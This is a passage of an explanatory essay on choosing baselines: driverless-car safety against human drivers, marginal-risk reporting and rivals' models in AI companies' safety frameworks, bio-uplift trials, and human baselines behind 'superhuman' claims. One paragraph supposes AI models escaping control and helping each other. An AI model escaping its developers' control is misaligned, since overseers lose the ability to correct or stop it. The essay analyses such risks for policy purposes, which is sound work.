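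Poor comparisons can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Most of the crash reports that NHTSA receives about driver assistance involve Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

### One trip in many classes

All these choices are versions of the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn observed that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Hájek discusses Venn's example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. The proportion of people who live to sixty-one differs between Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and people with tuberculosis.

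A car trip also belongs to more than one class. By Waymo's figures, a human driver's chance of an injury crash on a five-mile trip is about 1 in 53,000 at the average rate for all Waymo's cities, but 1 in 30,000 at the San Francisco rate. The trip may also be at night, in the rain, with a 60-year-old driver who has never had a crash. Each of these facts puts the trip in a narrower class with a different rate.

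Hájek separates two problems. The first is what the probability of an event is, if it changes with the class the event is placed in. Hájek answers that a probability is always relative to a condition. There is a probability of a crash given a human driver in San Francisco and another given a human driver in the rain, but no probability of a crash without any condition. On this view, the different human crash rates don't contradict each other. The second problem is which of these probabilities should guide a decision, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

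Narrower comparison classes can fit a case more closely, but they contain fewer events. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate. This estimate was based on only two crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. That makes the local figure nearly useless to a resident of Austin, and the more precise figure available is mostly about other cities. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* offers some help to people who make many predictions at once, such as insurers. Statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem across all the predictions, although they can't solve it for any one individual.

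Comparing a driverless car with human drivers requires choosing both the driving situations and the drivers. In the claim that a driverless car is safer than a sober human driver in San Francisco, "in San Francisco" limits the situations and "sober" limits the drivers. A fair comparison has to match the situations for the car and the human drivers, or the result may reflect differences in the streets rather than the driving. There is no similar rule for choosing the drivers, because that depends on the purpose of the comparison.

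### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer with them than they would otherwise be. No crash database records careful and competent drivers as a separate group.

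The first aim echoes criminal law, under which people are guilty of careless driving if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. This standard rules out the average driver as the benchmark, since the average includes drunk and reckless people. It also doesn't demand perfection, because careful people sometimes crash. If everyone in Britain began to drive worse, a rule like GAMAB would allow new vehicles to be worse too, but a court's idea of careful driving need not change. In this respect the standard resembles a fixed limit, even though its wording is comparative.

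The government could apply this standard to crash rates over millions of miles or to how a car behaves on a single occasion. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has proposed the second approach for deciding who is liable for a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* describes his proposal, under which liability depends on whether an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" could have handled the situation.

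These approaches can lead to different conclusions. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the collision, and that according to its model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If so, the car reacted better than an attentive person would have. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school, and a comparison that starts both drivers at the same speed leaves that out. The company's low overall crash rate doesn't show whether its car drove carefully on that street either.

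The Act's second aim involves a different comparison, between roads with the vehicles and roads without them, which depends on how much driving the vehicles add as well as how well they drive. On Waymo's own figures, a mile driven by one of its cars carries about 18% of the human risk of an injury crash. If its cars replace human driving, injury crashes rise only once they drive more than about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replace. If the passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, the cars replace no driving, and every mile adds some risk. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%.

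### Drivers who think they are better than average

People deciding whether to use a driverless car may compare it with themselves. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 4,566 people in three studies. Respondents wanted more safety when a machine was driving than when a human was. They also believed that they drove more safely than they did, and the safer they thought they were, the more safety they demanded of the machine.

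In Inverse's *Who's afraid of driverless cars*, Bonnefon explains that a car slightly safer than the average driver would make an average driver safer but a very good driver less safe, so a very good driver has reason to refuse it. But most people think they are very good drivers. Bonnefon mentions a survey in which only 2% of high school students rated their leadership skills below average. If drivers judged themselves the same way, only 2% would be interested in a car slightly safer than the average driver, although about half would be safer in it.

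Shariff and colleagues treat both the overconfidence and the extra demands on machines as biases, which proved hard to overcome. They warn that such high demands could delay a technology that saves lives. Only the overconfidence is clearly a mistake about facts. People could also want a machine to be safer than a person because they dislike giving up control, or because they worry that one software fault could affect thousands of cars at once. And people are entitled to compare the car with themselves when making their own decisions, even if a regulator should consider all the drivers the cars would replace.

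The survey respondents could only imagine driverless cars, and Waymo's measured lead is much larger than "slightly better than average". Someone who crashes half as often as the average driver in the independent study has about 2 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 37% lower than that. A robotaxi passenger who would otherwise have called a taxi doesn't need to estimate their own driving skill, because the relevant comparison is with the taxi driver.

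## When a developer says a model adds little risk, what is the baseline?

A driverless taxi usually takes the place of a human driver. A new AI model more often joins other models, search engines and textbooks that people go on using. Developers therefore often report how much risk a model adds to the risk that already exists, which they call its marginal risk:

marginal risk of model *m* = R(*B* with *m*) − R(*B*)

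A model's marginal risk is the amount it raises the chance of a particular harm above a baseline. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% a year in a world without modern AI and 2% in a world with the models already on sale. A new model would raise the chance from 1% to 2% if it were the only one in existence, but it raises the chance from 2% to 2.1% when added to the existing models. Its marginal risk is therefore 1 percentage point at the first baseline and 0.1 points at the second. The absolute risk after the release is 2.1% whichever baseline is used.

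Chen and colleagues use the same subtraction for an organisation that replaces a human reviewer with a model. In that case the reviewer leaves, whereas older models usually remain after a developer releases a new one, along with the risk they added.

### Where the idea came from

The term became common in AI policy through a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) anyone can download. A policy brief described in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recommended judging these models by the risk they add to closed models or to older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this recommendation into six steps:

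1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checks seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps for assessing the risk a model adds, and finds six of them incomplete. According to the paper, this doesn't make the studies wrong, but they can't show on their own that open models increase the risk to society. For example, a language model that gives accurate facts about a disease adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

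Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess two kinds of misuse and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images to be considerable. People made such images with Photoshop long before modern AI, but open models let non-experts make convincing images of a particular person, and the safeguards are easy to remove. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models.

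That second judgement was about the models of early 2024. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If an open model had the same abilities, the low risk added by earlier open models would not be enough to show that it would also add little. That model's marginal risk would also depend on whether the baseline included Astra, which people can use only through OpenAI.

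Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model in closed form. They warn that their steps are not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because the steps don't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models. Even a good comparison made at release can go out of date, because others can retrain an open model and weaken its safeguards.

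### Before AI or after it

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide developers' baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the models already available, especially those that increase the risk most. In the cyberattack example, the pre-AI baseline is 1% and the post-AI baseline is 2%.

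The trouble with a post-AI baseline is that it moves, so small increases can build up as they can along a chain of medical devices. If a developer may release any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk already present, and every release adds exactly that much, the risk grows like this:

R after *n* releases = R at the start × 1.05ⁿ

After twenty releases, a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has become 2.65%, although every release passed the test.

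The increase allowed for each release also grows, from 0.05 percentage points for the first to about 0.13 for the twentieth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms for a similar reason, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If each release could add only 0.05 points, twenty releases would double the risk instead of multiplying it by 2.65, but the risk would still have no ceiling. With a limit of 50% above a pre-AI baseline, the ninth release would fail if each release raised the risk by 5% over the one before.

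Five companies that each release four models a year would reach twenty releases in one year. A company can also pass a strict test by adding risk in smaller steps. If the limit is 3%, a model that adds 5% fails, but two successive models that add 2.5% each both pass and together add about the same risk.

The calculation assumes that every release adds as much risk as it is allowed to and that nothing else reduces the risk. In practice, many models add none, and better defences may lower the total. The calculation shows that absolute risk can rise a lot even when every model passes its tests, but it doesn't predict how dangerous AI will become. Ziosi and colleagues worry that such a rise could go undetected when developers' baselines shift and no two companies use the same one. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind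 the risk and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Measured against a pre-AI baseline, a model will show a high marginal risk even if anyone can already download another model that has the same abilities and gives attackers everything they need. Blocking the second model may then protect nobody. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A baseline fixed in 2023 leaves out those changes too.

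### What companies compare their models with

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then apply. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. At least six took some account of other companies' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table shows the position in the framework version named in each row.

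| Company and version | What it compares a model with | How other companies' models can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For one threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | They can form part of the case for going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, or its own researchers' work in 2024 | OpenAI may relax safeguards under three conditions |
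| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other publicly available models, when it sets security levels | It may lower security if those models have similar abilities and weaker protection |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | A catastrophe that would happen anyway doesn't count against the model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information now available, including open models | They raise the baseline |
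| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | They may raise the baseline, if "existing tools" includes them |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still describes some safeguards as having little social value unless the whole industry uses them.

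Meta's test can miss a risk entirely. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if the catastrophe wouldn't occur without that model. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, the catastrophe could occur without one of them because the other would still be available, so on a literal reading neither model would meet the test. The counterfactual account of harm has the same problem with Batman's heart attack and the cannonball. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

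OpenAI uses one kind of baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide what to do about it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help towards known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021. Rival models don't affect that judgement, however many there are. But if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, and then meet three conditions:

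1. The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
3. Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The third condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 99%, 95% and 60% of dangerous requests. If all three followed this condition alone, the first two could fall to 61%. The limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards therefore depends almost entirely on the first condition, and on how well OpenAI can judge whether it is met.

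OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 baseline for biology and chemistry. It also leaves the older document in use. OpenAI began rewriting that document in the summer, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's September 1 announcement that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity still linked to the April 2025 version.

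### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the company could consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Until 2026, Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

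In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and separated what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) says the old policy aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description slightly oversimplifies the old policy, given the October 2024 exception. But Anthropic no longer promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry if others don't.

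The fixed baseline in version 3.4 is in a footnote to a single threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. The footnote's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, the threshold could become impossible for later models to reach, because once one model could replace the specialist, no team would have to recruit a specialist and the next model would replace nobody.

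Anthropic's baseline, the best models of 2023, differs slightly from OpenAI's, the tools of 2021, because it includes GPT-4. A model only as helpful as GPT-4 would add no risk over Anthropic's baseline but might add some over OpenAI's.

Anthropic uses a different baseline for the threshold at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It compares progress with the past pace, rather than with what would have happened without AI. One way to meet the threshold is for progress to run at double the rate Anthropic would expect and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Version 3.4 clarifies that the threshold isn't met if progress stays steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress.

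Under the policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each threat. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

If Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how that comparison affected its decision. It must state what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role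 in appointing directors. If the argument that Anthropic adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

These rules are stricter than anything in OpenAI's framework about who must approve such an argument. Still, Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a "major role". It defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so someone also has to judge which risks are unavoidable.

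An appendix covers what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their efforts. These commitments don't cover the case in which several companies are close together and some are careless, which is when developers are most tempted to argue that their own model adds little risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but doesn't promise to.

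### Does a careless rival change what a careful company should do?

The argument for counting rivals' models in the baseline is that the public faces the total risk, not one company's share. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one has strong safeguards and the other has none. If attackers can switch freely, they will all use the unprotected model, and the other company's safeguards will stop nobody. Anthropic goes further, arguing that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

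This argument justifies continuing to build models much more than it justifies relaxing their safeguards, which is what OpenAI's clause is about. A company that pauses development could lose its influence over the field, whereas one that keeps an existing filter usually only loses some money and annoys some customers. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may even attract customers and staff.

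To make this argument, a company also has to establish that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker and that lowering its own would add no meaningful risk. Companies find it hard to determine how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Rivals may also keep their safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and a company under competitive pressure has a motive to underestimate those safeguards.

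Even if the developer gets all this right, whether lowering its safeguards adds risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues point out that it adds little risk only if attackers know about the other, unprotected model and can easily switch to it. If 30 of 100 would-be attackers would stay with the developer's model, its safeguards still stop up to 30 people. Attackers may also do more with two unprotected models than with one, if the models are good at different things.

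The number of accidents depends much more simply on the number of users. If two chatbots each give dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, and each has a million conversations a day, together they give it 20 times a day. The first company's 10 errors don't prevent any of the second company's. Loss of control over a model is similar. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, and two escaped models might also help each other.

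With larger probabilities, individual shares can become misleadingly small. Suppose three companies each have a 50% chance of building an extremely powerful system. The first success decides the outcome for everyone, and half the time that outcome is a catastrophe. The risk is 25% with one company, 37.5% with two and 43.75% with three. Each company can correctly say that, given the other two, it adds only 6.25 percentage points. But those three shares add up to 18.75 points, so 25 points of the total risk are missing from every company's marginal analysis.

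This answers the objection to marginal reasoning that, with only three companies, each must be responsible for about a third of the risk, so dividing it up can't make a terrible risk acceptable. A third of 43.75% would be 14.6 points, and the marginal figure is less than half of that. Dividing the total equally is roughly right when risks are small and independent, but not when any one company's success would be enough. However, the correction makes the marginal argument look worse, because each company's figure is calculated as if the other two will continue. None of the three calculations covers the option of all three stopping, which would remove the whole risk.

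A defender can reply that one company can't make that choice for the others, and that it should forecast their behaviour realistically. That is fair for a single decision, but as a general policy it can help make the forecast come true. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. If companies instead committed publicly to safeguards that didn't depend on rivals, each would have less reason to expect the others to be careless.

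Courts have faced this problem in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable. In other industries, too, a competitor's failures rarely lower the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline telling a regulator that it needs fewer precautions because another airline has had more deaths. GAMAB compares a new railway with existing ones, but it doesn't give a safer railway a reason to become as dangerous as the worst.

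The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information for others to confirm that they comply. This would stop the minimum from falling, provided the baseline were fixed at a particular date. If developers recalculated it every year, one careless newcomer could lower it for everyone.

### Measuring what a model adds

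Nobody can run the world twice, once with a model and once without it, but researchers can do something similar with people. In an uplift trial, they assign participants at random to do a task either with a model or without it. The difference between the groups' average scores is the uplift:

uplift = average score with the model − average score of the control group

In a trial, the control group is the baseline. The trial measures how much better people perform with the model, which is only one part of marginal risk. It doesn't measure how many people would try to do harm or whether anyone would stop them. For dangerous subjects, researchers also use substitute or partial tasks, and success at those may not carry over to the real task.

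In 2024, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published a trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. They recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cite this trial and another from 2024, by Mouton and colleagues, as showing no significant gain in access to information over the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle.

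A year later, Anthropic reported a larger effect in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants in small groups wrote plans, which graders scored. The control group, which had only ordinary internet resources, averaged 25%, compared with 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic gave margins of ±11 to 13 percentage points for these averages, so the exact size of the effect is quite uncertain.

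*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that tested practical laboratory work rather than written answers. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the whole core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

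That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a large advantage, so the trial doesn't prove that the models added no risk. When so few people finish, a trial needs more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate from 5% to 10%. The trial does give a reason not to assume that a high score for a written plan means success in a laboratory. But it tested models from mid-2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are much more capable.

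All these control groups had the internet, but the choice of control group can change the result as much as the choice of model can. Anthropic's three averages show this, because the Sonnet 4 group can stand in for people who already have a less capable model. (Anthropic actually released both models on the same day.)

| What the control group has | Control score | Score with Opus 4 | Uplift | Ratio |
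|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 |
| Internet and the lesser model | 42% | 63% | 21 points | 1.5 |

The 63% is the same in both rows. If a company had decided in advance that doubling people's scores was too dangerous, Opus 4 would fail in the first row and pass in the second. Both comparisons are useful, the first for measuring how far AI has changed what people can do and the second for measuring what this release would change. But if a company always gave its control group the previous model, scores could rise from 25% to nearly 100% over several releases without any single release doubling them.

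The pre-AI comparison is also getting harder to make. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a control group with "only the internet" may be using a language model unless the researchers block it. Even if researchers block the tools, participants keep what they have already learned from them. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, but a trial in 2026 can't recruit people who have spent the last five years without AI.

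## Which humans does a claim of human-level or superhuman performance refer to?

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, whereas a claim that a model is "human-level" or "superhuman" compares the model itself with people. This comparison usually relies on a human baseline, which is the score of a described group on the same test. No test can cover every group that "human" could refer to, such as novices, professionals, champions and committees.

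Food tasting is a simple example, because almost anyone can do it. *TasteBench* (2026) tests how well AI models predict which of two foods a panel of tasters rated higher. The best model was right for 66.1% of pairs. The researchers scored 627 untrained tasters in the same way, by comparing each one's ratings with the average of the others. The median taster scored 65.0%, so the model was slightly better than a typical person. But a quarter of the tasters scored about 75% or more, and the highest score a model could be expected to reach was about 82.5%. On a wider set of pairs, the model did about as well as a panel of two people. Someone could therefore truthfully call it better than the typical human, worse than many humans or equal to two humans. (Each taster tried only some of the foods, so part of the spread between tasters is luck.)

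### Parity with human translators

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Their study compared the system with two classes of human translator, professionals and non-professionals. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations one sentence at a time on a scale of 0 to 100. The system's translations and a set of professional ones both averaged about 69, and the system's scored significantly better than those by non-professionals.

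Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. This makes parity easier to reach with a small test than with a large one, because a small test can miss a real difference.

Two other teams retested the same machine translations later that year. One team, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, asked professional translators to choose between machine and human translations of texts originally written in Chinese. Each translator judged some texts one sentence at a time and others as whole articles.

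| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy of whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency of single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency of whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's lead in the first row could easily be chance, but the human leads in the other three are statistically significant. A machine might translate a company's name one way in the first sentence and another way in the third. Each sentence looks fine by itself, so only someone who reads the whole article will notice.

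Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the choice of texts and raters in Microsoft's test. About half of the "Chinese" articles were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate again. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. The researchers also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human and machine translations apart. The human translations contained mistakes, so better ones might have widened the gap.

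Both teams left the system unchanged and used the human translations from Microsoft's study. They changed who judged the translations, how much text the judges saw and where the articles came from. So a claim of parity can fail even when everyone agrees on which humans did the task.

### Crowd workers and reading tests

IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In the following decades, researchers who tested language models were usually less precise about which humans they compared the models with. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examines how the creators of popular language tests arrived at their human scores. On one of these tests, SuperGLUE, the best systems beat the human score on six of the ten tasks, and humans ranked eighth on the overall leaderboard.

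On almost every task, the humans answered only a small part of the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100, about 3% of the total, and scored 89.0%. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. The highest score among the five leading systems was 92.4%, so chance could explain the systems' lead over the humans.

On most tasks, the human answer was a majority vote, often among five people, but on one task the researchers averaged individual scores instead. This choice can change the human score a lot. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. A system that scores 90% would then be better than any of the five but worse than their majority vote. In practice the gain from voting is smaller, because people tend to make mistakes on the same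 confusing questions.

Low pay may have given people little reason to try hard. Workers on ReCoRD, a reading task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on some other tasks earned $23.75. Some of the official answers were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that such mistakes favour machines, because a careful reader loses a point while a system trained on similar questions may gain one by learning the patterns that led to the error.

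Human baselines are still a problem in evaluations of today's models, which are far more capable than the systems in this audit. In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between humans and AI. Their checklist covers how researchers design the baseline, recruit people, run the test, analyse the results and report them. A reader should be able to learn, for example, who took part, how the researchers chose them, what training and pay they received, and whether they answered the same questions as the model.

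### The best of three experts

Newer tests often recruit people with much more skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments in AI research and learn from the results. The model proposes each experiment, and a separate AI coding agent carries it out, using up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, tackled the eight tasks with the same coding agent and the same limits. The human baseline for each task is the best human attempt at it. The main measure is:

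compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. The lead looks smaller if one compares only the final results. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. One could therefore describe the same runs as "more than twice as good as an expert" or "14% better than an expert".

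The 24 experts were spread across eight tasks, an average of three per task, so on a typical task the model beat the best of about three experts, not the best of 24. That baseline is closer to a good expert than to an outstanding one. The best of three people chosen at random from a profession will on average be better than 75% of that profession, whereas the best of 24 would be better than 96%.

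The median expert would be easier to beat than the best one. If the median expert needed twice as much computing time as the best to reach the same score, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 would rise from 2.3 to about 4.6. The multiplier for the older Opus 4.8 would rise from 0.84 to about 1.7, which would put it ahead of humans instead of behind them. But the date when models overtook experts wouldn't change much. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so models would have overtaken the median expert only about three months before the best one. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months, the gap would have been more than a year.

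The test's scoring favours the humans, because it compares their best attempt with the model's average over six attempts per task. A human attempt also costs $9,123, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5, so a company could run the model 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result.

The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now do. Nor were they working without AI, since the coding agent wrote all their code. So the baseline represents neither a researcher in 2020 nor a typical one in 2026. In a harder version of four tasks, the researchers didn't tell the models how they would score the solutions, and the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the experts had not done the harder version, so the lower figure compares a model that lacked the scoring rule with people who had it. (With only four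 tasks, the fall could also be chance.)

Other tests of research judgement compare AI with different humans. Anthropic built one from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which the right answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time, so "human-level" performance on this test would mean a score of 77%.

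*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models with one leading political scientist, based on that person's published work. The newest models designed better studies than those in the published work but mostly failed to find better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with research communities. Models were given the literature up to 2025, and their proposals were checked for how closely they resembled what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. A single human researcher might also do badly on this test, because hundreds of people together pursue many ideas that none of them would have thought of alone.

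These tests measure different skills and use different people, so the choice of people can't explain all the disagreement. Designing an experiment for a given problem, for example, takes a different skill from choosing the problem. A headline that AI has "superhuman research taste" leaves out which skill was tested and which people the AI was compared with.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed humans

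The choice of human could also matter for policy. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Taken literally, such a limit would require deciding which humans and which abilities count. Chess programs, for example, have been far better than every human for decades, but nobody proposes to restrict them for that reason.

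The suggested yardstick avoids this problem by leaving humans out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began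 to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The corresponding perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1.

A limit on loss is a fixed limit, since a company could check it without testing any people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans were worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next piece of text from the web, so AI exceeded human ability at this task years ago. Altman and Brockman care about loss because models with lower loss tend to be better at other things, not because they are worried about AI beating humans at this task.

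Someone still has to work out which abilities come with which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. The open problems in mathematics are a useful marker because solving one compares a model with everyone who has tried, without recruiting a human baseline. Solving one is a weaker sign if few people have seriously attempted it. But OpenAI could place this marker at 0.76 only after its models had got there, and a limit meant to stop the next dangerous ability would have to rely on a forecast.

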